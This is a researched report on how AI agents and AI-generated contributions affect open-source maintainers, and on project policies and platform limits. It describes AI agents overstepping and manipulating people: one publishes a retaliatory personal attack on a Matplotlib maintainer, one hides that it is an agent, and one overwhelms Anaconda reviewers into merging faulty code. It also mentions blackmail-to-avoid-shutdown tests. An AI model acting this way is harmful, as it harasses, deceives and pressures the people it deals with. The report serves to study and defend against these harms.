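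Developers keep adding new bugs, too. Replying to Tarreau in *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) argued that projects should examine changes just as closely before merging them. Curl already runs AI reviewers on pull requests alongside human ones. Stenberg finds that the AI reviewers often catch a problem or two after the humans have run out of objections, but says they are not good enough to replace human reviewers.

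## How have AI agents put pressure on maintainers or won their trust?

In the publicly reported cases, AI agents have attacked one maintainer by name, worn another down with plausible replies, and got changes merged by people who thought the agent was a human newcomer. The quiet approaches achieved more than the open attack. None came close to gaining the right to merge changes and publish releases, which the attacker at xz obtained.

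### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh (2026) describes what happened after he turned down an agent's pull request. He is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He had noticed a way to make part of it slightly faster and written it up as a task for newcomers. The project reserves such tasks so that beginners can learn on something small but useful, with a maintainer's help. In his second post on the affair, Shambaugh says that the write-up and speed tests took him longer than making the change himself would have.

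The pull request came from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as "MJ Rathbun", a specialist in scientific code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier for running AI agents on one's own computer. Matplotlib wants a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code, and its contributing guide bars agents from opening pull requests themselves. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), the project closed the pull request under that rule on 11 February 2026.

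The agent replied with a link to its own blog (Willison, 2026), which now had a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post cited Shambaugh's contribution record to call him a hypocrite, and claimed that he had closed the pull request out of prejudice and insecurity, to protect his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as facts. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back".

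The agent then apologised on GitHub and on its blog. But the attack stayed online, and the account kept sending pull requests to other projects.

None of this got the code merged. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth it, so they would have turned the change down from a human too. But the post did persuade some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog without reading the GitHub discussion. This is one person's impression, and people who comment on such stories aren't typical, but it suggests that an attack can damage a maintainer's reputation without changing their decision.

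The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that its reporter had used AI, which had made up the quotations.

Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well placed to cope with the post. He knew at once that its author was an agent, not an obsessive person who might turn up at his door. He had used similar tools, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and could spend hours that day writing a public reply. A maintainer with less time or experience might have found the post much more frightening, or might have merged the next pull request to avoid another post.

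### Whether anybody told the agent to do it

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously with an account that Shambaugh quotes in his fourth post. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

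The operator says they supervised the agent very little. Most of their messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They deny ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. Once people started complaining, they wrote only that the agent should act more professionally. One sentence of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not".

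They also published the agent's SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that describes an agent's personality. It opens with a statement that the agent is important, followed by "Your a scientific programming God!" The agent's instructions are to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not back down when it is right. The file also includes the line "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt meant to bypass its safety training, and the file contained none.

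OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the standard version includes an invitation to do so. The operator couldn't say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Some of the text has spelling mistakes typical of a person and some reads like a model's writing, so the operator and the agent may both have contributed to it.

The best independent evidence is the account's activity on GitHub. In his third post, Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, so software was almost certainly doing the routine work. But the log doesn't record what the operator typed to the agent before or during those 8 hours.

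Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions to do so | 75% | Continuous activity; long posts written too fast for a person, in a typical AI style; the operator's denial; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and may have made up the published file |
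| A human posed as an agent | 5% | No known attack of this kind had happened before; people had often posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that nobody could establish from the information online whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. When the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) linked to the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The published file only partly resolves this objection, since it came from the anonymous person whose honesty is in question. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the case with the word "Allegedly".

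A reader raised a more specific objection in the comments under Shambaugh's fourth post. She thought the attack was too different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that the operator had been role-playing as MJ Rathbun, had taken the rejection personally, and had retaliated in character. This would also fit the activity log, because the operator would have needed to type only one prompt.

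Software very likely wrote and uploaded the post, and Shambaugh's 5% estimate that a human did it without any agent seems about right. His 20% estimate that someone directed the attack may be too low, because much of the evidence against it comes from the operator, who had good reason to play down their part.

Some later accounts are more confident. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of reported AI misbehaviour, states that the agent acted outside both its instructions and its operator's intentions. But the operator's statement is the only evidence of those intentions. And an agent could produce a post like this by following the instructions not to back down and to call things out, although it would have to ignore the one about not being an asshole.

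### What follows from each explanation

Shambaugh argues that the exact answer makes little practical difference because all the possibilities are bad. That is true for a maintainer who finds such a post about themselves, but the answer matters more to anyone trying to prevent another one.

If the agent acted without instructions, closing a pull request can set off a personal attack that nobody wanted, and such attacks would become more common as people left more agents unattended. Anthropic had reported tests in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, in scenarios that it called contrived and extremely unlikely. The Matplotlib case would be a real example of related, milder behaviour. Maintainers could do very little to prevent a repeat. The people best placed to do so would be operators, who could insist on approving whatever their agents publish, and the companies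 that train the models.

If the operator ordered the attack, the agent was a tool that made harassment easy. Shambaugh points out that one person with a hundred agents could go after thousands of people. Safer default settings wouldn't help much against someone determined to cause harm, so being able to trace an agent to its operator and hold the operator responsible would matter more.

If a human wrote everything, the case is not evidence of how agents behave, but it would still show how useful the excuse "my agent did it" can be. A commenter on Shambaugh's second post similarly said that blurring the line between people and their software lets deliberate cruelty pass as a technical fault.

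Whichever explanation is right, Shambaugh could reject the change but could not stop the agent. He had to use his blog to ask its operator to contact him. When the operator did, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time during those six days and has not explained why they left it running.

### Small changes to dozens of projects

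The same month, the supply chain security company Socket reported on a much more polite AI agent. Using the GitHub account "Kai Gritun", it opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects in two weeks, and maintainers merged some of them. The agent didn't disclose on GitHub that it was an AI. It also emailed maintainers to offer paid services.

Socket's article gave no evidence that the account was malicious, and the account didn't gain merge rights in any project. Someone trying to find clients might behave the same way. Projects that merged its good fixes benefited.

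The speed of Kai Gritun's account matters for trust because a maintainer like Lamb, who plans to favour accounts with some history, would learn less from that history if an agent can build it in a fortnight. The account sent more than seven pull requests a day, but rarely more than one to the same project, so each maintainer would have seen only a newcomer with a small patch. Its merged work was real, unlike the faked records that OpenSSF warned about in 2024, so a maintainer who checked the profile would have found nothing false in it.

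Nondisclosure is also a problem when the code is fine. Maintainers often review a newcomer's first patch patiently because they hope the newcomer will stay. If the newcomer is an agent looking for customers, the maintainer has given up an evening under a false impression.

### An agent in Fedora's bug tracker

A more worrying case arose at Fedora, the Linux distribution. On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on testing it, wrote to the project's mailing lists about the account of a contributor, Nathan Giovannini, which seemed to be running an AI agent on Fedora's bug reports. The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs in packages it had no power to fix, and had closed others as soon as somebody proposed a fix. In one case it had confidently blamed a user's firmware and recommended installing a driver, advice that Williamson considered difficult and potentially harmful.

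The agent had also sent code to projects that Fedora draws on, including an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected, the account replied with AI-written justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026), a personal blog's retelling, says that the faulty code shipped in an Anaconda release on 26 May, that developers reversed it on 2 June, and that the agent had approached at least six outside projects. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a summary of LWN's report, says that some of those projects accepted its pull requests and that Fedora has since revoked the account's group privileges.

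Later on the 27th, Giovannini said that someone had stolen his login details and that he hadn't been behind the agent. Williamson wasn't sure what to believe, because the GitHub account that Giovannini now called his official one was an hour old and his emails didn't read like his earlier ones. Williamson thought that Giovannini might be telling the truth or might have been running the agent all along, or that the emails might come from an attacker who still controlled his accounts. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes the account as hijacked, but Williamson hadn't settled on that explanation.

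Williamson reviewed everything the account had done in the bug tracker that year. The first suspicious change was on 7 April, and such activity became regular after 12 May. He found nothing that looked outright malicious.

A member of the Anaconda team replied that he still found the episode very troubling. The team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what seemed to be a keen new contributor. The contributor's replies became slightly odd after a while, but they were always plausible, and the contributor didn't argue or ignore questions. The team member worried that the early stage of an attack like the one on xz could look almost the same, though he didn't claim that this was an attack.

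Pasted AI replies had already annoyed de Icaza and Lamb. At Anaconda, such replies wore down a maintainer, who merged code that he or she had objected to. Red Hat, Fedora's main sponsor, develops Anaconda, so the people involved were probably paid staff who could ask colleagues for help. A volunteer working alone would presumably find it harder to keep objecting.

Maintainers don't always get the chance to object. In early 2026, an account describing itself as an autonomous agent compromised several projects through their automated workflows, without needing a reviewer's approval.

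### What agents make cheaper, and what still takes time

The table sets the three agent cases beside the xz attack:

| Case | Length | Approach | What the account obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | 14 months from first patch to first direct merge | Useful work, while other accounts complained about slow maintenance | The right to merge changes and publish releases |
| Matplotlib | A few days | A published attack on a maintainer | Nothing |
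| Kai Gritun | 2 weeks | Small patches to many projects, and emails to maintainers | Some merged changes |
| Fedora | About 7 weeks | Apparent helpfulness and plausible answers to objections | Merged changes, including a faulty one in the installer |

AI agents have made it easier to put pressure on maintainers. At xz, a person had to write each complaint to Collin. An agent can research a maintainer's history and write a long personal attack within hours, and it can answer every objection to a patch without getting tired. The maintainer still has to read and consider each reply. At Anaconda, that difference in effort was apparently enough for the pressure to work.

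The Matplotlib attack was poor social engineering by comparison. It publicly insulted Shambaugh over a change of little value and drew thousands of people's attention to the account that posted it. The complaints at xz were subtler, because they were about a real problem and offered Collin a way to solve it. Both campaigns played on a maintainer's self-doubt, but only the one against Collin also exploited a real need for help.

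Agents also make useful work easier, as Przymus and Durieux expected after studying Jia Tan's routine chores at xz. Jia Tan's 500 or so patches took more than two years. At Kai Gritun's rate, an account would open 500 pull requests in about ten weeks, though it wouldn't earn much trust from pull requests that nobody merges.

Trust is harder to speed up. Jia Tan worked on xz for more than a year before Collin allowed direct merges. Kai Gritun's patches were spread across so many projects that few maintainers can have got to know the account. The agent at Fedora stayed longer, but its mistakes in the bug tracker exposed it. Maintainers may not be able to rely on such mistakes for long. De Icaza saw AI fixes go from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year, and a more capable agent would presumably make fewer of the errors that Williamson noticed.

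An agent's operator can avoid having to earn trust by taking over an account that projects already trust. If Giovannini's story is true, this happened at Fedora. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases at xz and in the Shai-Hulud attacks also came from trusted accounts. He concludes that restricting who can contribute reduces the volume of contributions but doesn't solve the problem of trust. The Fedora case supports his conclusion, although the agent there also used newly suspicious GitHub accounts that the projects it approached did not already trust.

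There is no public evidence that anyone has used an agent to carry out a patient, xz-style attack. This is only weak reassurance, because a patient attacker would try to leave none.

### How common such cases are

Agents that attack or wear down maintainers appear to be rare compared with the number of pull requests that agents open, but nobody seems to count these cases. The closest thing to a count comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who searched posts on X for screenshots and shared chats showing an AI system acting deceptively or against its user's wishes. They found 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

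A language model scored each incident from 0 to 9 for how strongly the evidence pointed to scheming, which the researchers define as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share. Only incidents that scored at least 5 were included. Only the Matplotlib case scored 8, and none scored 9. Nearly three quarters of the included incidents scored 5, the score for cases where the behaviour was minor, the evidence incomplete or the report not entirely credible.

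The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the five months. Posts that passed the first, looser screening rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the rise. But the figures depend on who chose to post on X, and more people were using agents by March. They also cover every kind of AI system and user. Many of the incidents had nothing to do with open source, and the study has no separate figure for maintainers.

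The slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected provide a second rough check. Contributors protested in only about 73 of nearly 1,800 cases. Most of the protests the researchers describe are mild, such as questioning the decision or asking the maintainer to reopen the pull request, but some contributors lashed out. The study doesn't separate agents from people, so it can't show how many of the protests an agent wrote by itself. Maintainers suspected malicious code in just three of the pull requests.

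Open hostility is much more likely than misplaced trust to appear in these sources. An attack on a named person is meant to be public, and its target has good reason to publicise it, but a maintainer who merges an undisclosed agent's patch may never learn that there was anything to report. The Anaconda team had noticed something slightly odd about its new contributor, but the agent was discovered only when Williamson looked through the bug tracker.

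## What rules have projects made for AI-generated contributions, and are they followed?

Among popular projects with written rules on AI, most allow AI-generated code if a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. There is very little evidence on whether contributors follow these rules. Maintainers can rarely prove that an AI system wrote a contribution, so when they enforce a rule, they are often guessing.

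### What the policies require

Hora and colleagues looked for AI contribution policies, meaning written rules on whether and how contributors may use AI, in the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They searched contribution guides, dedicated policy files and the instruction files that agents load, then read the matches and removed false ones. They found policies in 245 repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM, for a total of 281. Each of the three researchers classified a third of the policies, and two of them agreed on 90% of the labels in a test sample of 30.

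| Rule | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the change | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments, discussions and review replies | 27.8% |
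| Forbids AI in issues, bug reports or security reports | 14.6% |

The search found a policy in only about one in eight of the 2,000 repositories. Those repositories had a median of 328 contributors, so the table describes large projects and reveals little about packages with a single maintainer.

The share of projects that ban AI varies with the sample. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) also used a community-maintained list of 106 projects' policies, 36% of which banned AI. RedMonk, an analyst firm, surveyed 86 organisations and found that most formal policies permit AI. Bans were concentrated in low-level systems projects, where reviewers have the least time to spare.

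Hora and colleagues see no early sign of a move towards restriction. An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI, compared with 83.3% in the later, larger sample. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study classed a policy as negative if it discouraged AI, while the later one did so only if the policy forbade it. The later sample also included less popular projects.

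### How projects word their rules

The Zig programming language has one of the strictest bans: "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". Similarly, 15 of the 281 policies forbid AI in every kind of contribution.

Other bans have exceptions. The *AI Policy* of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, bans "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from a language model's output. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) explains that this means roughly 15 lines or more, the length at which copyright starts to matter. Maintainers may still accept AI-generated test cases, since a bad test is easier to remove later than bad code. Contributors may also use AI to find bugs, study code or translate their messages.

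Hosting platforms can also ban AI-generated contributions, in which case their projects don't decide entirely for themselves. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, recently changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models.

The Linux kernel allows AI-generated code, and its *AI Coding Assistants* applies the usual licensing requirements to it. According to a repost of the text, *Guidance for AI tools and developers using AI assistance*, the human contributor must take full responsibility for the code and add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit it. An "Assisted-by" line originally named the AI tool and model version.

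In July 2026 the kernel's developers cut this second line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026) argued in *coding-assistants* that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little or no useful information. In an earlier draft, Brauner noted that the shorter line would still alert reviewers who wanted to take extra care with AI-generated code.

The rust-analyzer project, which develops a tool for Rust programmers, asks for "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI". This is stricter than requiring disclosure, because a contributor can truthfully label a patch as AI-generated without having read it. LLVM, like Matplotlib, protects its tasks for beginners, and LLVM contributors may not use AI on issues labelled "good first issue".

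Many projects that allow AI-generated code still want people to write their own messages. NumPy, SciPy and Matplotlib, for example, accept AI-assisted code if contributors disclose it, but prohibit AI-written issue descriptions. Robles and German explain that tests can expose faulty code, but somebody has to try to reproduce a reported bug to find out whether it is real. The curl team had the same problem with false security reports.

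Some policies specifically restrict agents that work without supervision. Rust-analyzer doesn't let them open pull requests or issues, and Bitcoin's main software project doesn't let them open or drive pull requests. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, directly instructs any fully autonomous agent to stop and to "EXCLUDE llama.cpp from your list of contribution targets". This can work only if the agent reads the file and follows it, but including the instruction takes the maintainers little effort.

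Hora and colleagues found explicit bans on autonomous agents in 26 cases, under a tenth of the number of policies. Their conclusion that such agents remain largely forbidden goes further than this count. The much more common requirement for human involvement would also rule out an unsupervised agent, though its operator may not realise it.

Contributors who work on several projects may also break one project's rules by following another's. RustPython requires an "Assisted-by" line and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many coding agents add automatically. The Python library Requests accepts code written with AI, but contributors "must remove any LLM co-author tags" and take ownership of every line.

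### What happens to people who break the rules

Hora and colleagues also recorded what the policies threaten to do about slop, and found 188 countermeasures of ten kinds:

| Countermeasure | Number |
|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 |
| Ban or block the user | 39 |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
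| Add instructions for agents | 4 |
| Label the pull request | 4 |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 |

The terminal project Ghostty keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI-generated work and blocks their future contributions. Other projects can use the list too. This saves their maintainers from repeating the same review, but if Ghostty lists someone by mistake, those projects may block that person as well.

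These threats don't show how often projects act on them. It's FOSS reports, for example, that the kernel's rules shipped with Linux 7.0 after a promise to put something in writing, which included no commitment to enforce it. A documentation patch, *docs*, warns only that leaving out the "Assisted-by" line "may impede the acceptance of your work".

Projects have been revising their rules quickly. Hora and colleagues traced 92 dedicated policy files in a set of 10,000 repositories. Eight of the files dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026, but about half had already changed at least once. Among those that changed, the median length grew from 45 lines to 50. Of 196 commits to these files, 31 had messages that clearly explained the reason for the change. Eight of these 31 were to improve quality controls, for example by demanding proof that an AI-assisted change works, and seven were to improve disclosure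 rules. Five enforced human accountability, five made the policy easier to find, three restricted AI use, and three extended the policy to activities such as AI-written reviews.

Some projects made their rules stricter, but NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

### Why projects ban or restrict AI

Robles and German looked for the reasons behind the rules in 209 projects. They had an AI model draft the classification, then checked every case by hand. Projects could give several reasons, and these were the main ones:

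| Reason | 42 projects that ban AI | 34 projects that set conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality and correctness | 33 | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Certifying who wrote the code | 15 | not listed |
| Trust and conversation between people | 15 | 14 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |
| Ethics, such as working conditions and energy use | 8 | not listed |
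| Security | 3 | not listed |
| Contributors must understand their changes | not listed | 34 |

The boundary between the two groups is unclear. The researchers quote Ghostty and Jellyfin, a media server, to illustrate the reasons for bans, but both projects allow AI-generated code under some conditions. Projects that simply permitted AI gave no reasons.

Maintainers' limited time matters about equally to projects that ban AI contributions and those that set conditions on them, so it doesn't explain why some choose a ban. The two groups differ more clearly on copyright. Projects with bans often worry that a model could reproduce somebody else's code that has an incompatible licence. Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux for Apple's computers, adds that models may have learned from leaked Apple material. Projects that set conditions are more likely to make the contributor responsible for such problems.

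Only 17 of the 209 projects explicitly distinguished newcomers from regular contributors in their rules, and some of those 17 let maintainers exempt people they trust. DuckDB, a database, was the only project to distinguish bug fixes from new features by name. Its stated reason is that reviewers can verify the result of a bug fix, whereas a new feature calls for judgement about design.

### The case for and against a ban

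Zig makes the best argument for a ban. Its developers see reviewing a newcomer's first pull request as an investment in someone who may become a trusted contributor. If an AI tool wrote the patch, the review may improve the code, but it doesn't help that person develop. This argument holds even if the patch is perfect, so better models don't weaken it. It also fits what the maintainers at EuroPython experienced, who missed mentoring people.

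A ban also spares maintainers from arguing over the merits of each patch. The maintainer of XScreenSaver, a collection of screensavers, tells contributors, "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it."

Copyright is a separate reason. GCC's licence, the GPL, lets people use and change the code on condition that they pass on the same freedoms, and copyright law makes that condition enforceable. The US Copyright Office has concluded that copyright requires a human author, although a person who directs an AI tool closely enough may qualify. A project that accepted a lot of code without a human author might find its licence harder to enforce.

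But a ban also turns away useful work, such as the patches that de Icaza welcomes at SwiftTerm. The case for investing in newcomers is weaker for a maintainer like him, who mainly wants a working fix. A ban can also exclude people with good reasons for using AI. Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, points out that contributors may use it to overcome a language barrier or accommodate a disability. GCC's exemptions for translation, screen readers and grammar help address part of this problem, but they don't help people whose disability makes typing code difficult.

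A more practical objection is that people will use AI anyway and hide it. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* summarises an argument about this among readers of LWN, the Linux news site. One wrote, "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another replied that people who lie about their patches eventually slip up, because they have to keep answering questions about code they didn't write. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that developers may emphasise, hide or blur their use of AI depending on what they think a project approves of.

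If contributors hide their use of AI, a ban makes oversight worse in one respect, because maintainers still receive AI-generated code but without the label that would have prompted a closer look. Bans make most sense for projects that want to train people or keep a clear record of human authorship. They are less convincing as a way to keep out bad code, since maintainers can reject bad code whoever wrote it.

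### Whether contributors follow the rules

Hora and colleagues leave compliance for future research, but they cite a 2019 study, from before coding agents, that gives reason to doubt that projects' rules are followed. In it, Elazhary and co-authors compared projects' contribution guidelines with what developers did and found that most projects deviated from the process they had prescribed.

Comparing the 48.8% of policies that require disclosure with the 13.9% of slop pull requests that disclosed AI use doesn't show how often contributors break the rules. Only 137 policies require disclosure, which is under 7% of the 2,036 projects and organisations examined, because the search found no policy for most of them. The projects that received the slop pull requests may not all have required disclosure. The sample also excludes good patches from contributors who disclosed AI use.

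Neither banning AI contributions nor accepting them with conditions seems to be enough to keep slop out. Click bans generative AI, while Transformers welcomes AI-assisted contributions if people coordinate and verify them, yet these two projects had the most slop, and both received hundreds of slop pull requests. Some of these may have arrived before the current rules, and the projects may have tightened their wording in response to the slop. The numbers might also have been higher without a policy.

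The most direct evidence on the effects of policies comes from Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026), who analysed 385 policies and looked at what changed in projects that adopted one. According to Hora and colleagues' summary, contributors disclosed AI use more often, maintainers engaged more, and review discussions became richer. Rahman and colleagues also mention differences in code quality, and describe all these changes as associated with the policies.

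AI policies are associated with more disclosure and longer discussions, but they may not be the cause, because projects choose when to adopt a policy. Maintainers who have just become worried about AI may write one and start asking contributors more questions in the same month. Those questions could lead to both changes even if nobody reads the policy.

Declared AI use was also rising quickly across open source. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 589,798 commits in 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages. The share with an explicit sign of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. A project that adopted a policy during that year would probably have seen more disclosure afterwards even without it. More disclosure may mean that more contributors are using AI, even if they are no more honest about it. To isolate a policy's effect, researchers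 would need to compare adopters with similar projects that had no policy, and to know how many people used AI without saying so.

A few maintainers have described trying to enforce their rules. In the LWN discussion, a maintainer of Linux's manual pages said that people admitted using AI when he confronted them about their patches. Some rewrote the patch by hand, and others left. But systemd dropped its requirement to label AI-assisted work because, one of its developers said, a competent programmer using a recent model produced work indistinguishable from human work.

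### Judging whether AI wrote a contribution

The manual pages maintainer thinks AI use is easy to recognise in substantial patches from people who aren't regular contributors, because these patches tend to contain basic mistakes close to places where the same thing is done perfectly. But if a skilled contributor used AI and the patch looked normal, the maintainer would not know.

Maintainers therefore rely on clues. Rahman and colleagues mention the description, the tests, the commit history, the contributor's replies, and signs that someone adapted the code by hand. None of these proves who wrote the code. In the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, maintainers cited an AI system's signature or leftover message in only 7 cases. Far more often, they gave no reason except that the pull request looked AI-generated, and bots did the same in 54 cases.

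Even a maintainer with fairly good judgement can make many false accusations when few pull requests are AI-generated. Suppose a maintainer recognises nine in ten AI-generated pull requests but also wrongly suspects one in ten human ones. If 50 of 100 pull requests are AI-generated, the maintainer will suspect 45 of those and 5 human ones. If only 10 are, the maintainer will suspect 9 of those and 9 human ones, so half of the suspicions will be wrong. These error rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for maintainers.

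Some policies allow punishment on suspicion alone. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, says it does not penalize AI use but will reject pull requests on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". A contributor who used no AI has little defence against that suspicion. Protests over slop pull requests are rare, but that is little reassurance, since a newcomer who feels insulted may leave without protesting. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of people whose pull requests were not accepted, in which about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. An accusation of cheating would presumably hurt more than an ordinary rejection.

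Some projects make it easier to correct mistakes in enforcing their AI rules. Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests that seem to involve no human as "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, invites people to resubmit if a bot has closed their pull request in error. GCC tells its community to presume good faith and to guide contributors who haven't yet followed the policy, which takes more of maintainers' time than the other two approaches.

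Maintainers can also enforce rules that don't depend on knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the code. They can ask any contributor to explain a change, show that it works, or split it into smaller parts, and close the pull request if the contributor doesn't. People who had used no AI would face the same test and wouldn't have to deny using it. This is probably the fairest way to apply the common requirement that a human understand the change. But it takes more time than closing a pull request immediately, and an AI system can supply plausible answers, as one did at Anaconda.

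Rules against autonomous agents are also hard to enforce when agents aren't disclosed. Matplotlib could apply its rule to MJ Rathbun because the account was openly run by an agent. Kai Gritun did not disclose that it was an agent, so a maintainer would have had to suspect this before applying an identical rule.

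## Can platform limits and automated review take over part of the checking?

Limits on pull requests can shorten a maintainer's queue, and automated reviewers can find some faults in the code. But most of these measures rely on things that are easy to count, such as open pull requests, account age or the number of changed lines, which give little indication of whether a change is safe to merge. In the best study of an AI reviewer, maintainers did more reviewing after they adopted it.

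### GitHub's limits on pull requests

MacManus (2026) points out in *PRs NOT Welcome* that GitHub left pull requests open to everyone by default for 18 years. By February 2026, GitHub had added two settings that let maintainers turn pull requests off completely or allow only collaborators (people the project has given access) to open them.

In June GitHub added a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests one person can have open in a repository. The cap applies to anyone without write access, the right to change the repository directly. A contributor who reaches it has to withdraw a pull request, or wait for a maintainer to deal with one, before opening another. GitHub exempts drafts, which are pull requests marked as unfinished, and lets maintainers put trusted contributors on a bypass list (GitHub, 2026). An agent's pull requests count towards its user's cap. Since August, an organisation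 has been able to apply one cap to all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

The reported effects come from GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, which quotes three pleased users and gives no measurements. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said enthusiastic users had been sending batches of nearly identical pull requests for a while, and AI had made this worse. The third user was from OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The OpenClaw project had received so many pull requests that it built its own bots to fight spam.

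Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 slop pull requests, sent by 1,074 accounts to 76 projects. Even a cap of one open pull request per account would have blocked at most 712 of them, or 40%. The real number would be lower, because projects closed half of these pull requests within about six hours, and each closure would have let the sender open another. At Click, where 256 accounts sent 291 of the pull requests, the cap would have blocked at most 35. A cap helps most against a few people who each send a lot. It would have done nothing about MJ Rathbun's single pull request to Matplotlib, and very little about Kai Gritun, which rarely sent more than one to the same project.

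GitHub admits that a per-repository cap does not stop someone who opens pull requests across hundreds of repositories, and says it is exploring ways to catch this. It is also considering requiring every pull request to link to an issue, though two thirds of the slop pull requests already did.

GitHub has a commercial interest in how this turns out because it sells Copilot, which both writes and reviews pull requests. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* repeats GitHub's figures that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that over a fifth of reviews on the platform involve an agent. Afroz and colleagues note that GitHub's contribution graphs and pull request counts reward visible activity, while maintainers clean up the results one pull request at a time. GitHub needs maintainers to stay, so it has good reason to make their queues bearable,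 but less reason to reduce the number of pull requests that agents open.

### Vouching and behavioural filters

Some projects check the person before they look at the code. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal, released Vouch, a tool for doing this. According to the documentation reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*, newcomers can't use the parts of a project that its maintainers have restricted until someone the project trusts vouches for them. Maintainers can also "denounce" people, which blocks them. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can combine their lists, so that a person trusted in one project is recognised in another.

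Vouching would probably have stopped most of the slop at Click, where hundreds of strangers sent one pull request each, but it would also have stopped a stranger's good first patch. Newcomers need somebody to vouch for them before they have any work to show, and finding that person is easiest for those who already know a maintainer or are comfortable joining a public discussion.

Vouching would not have stopped Jia Tan, the xz attacker, because Collin would surely have vouched for the account by mid-2022. A shared list of vouched accounts could have made matters worse, because Jia Tan also sent patches to other projects, where Collin's approval would have counted. Vouching also gives no protection if somebody steals a vouched account, as may have happened at Fedora.

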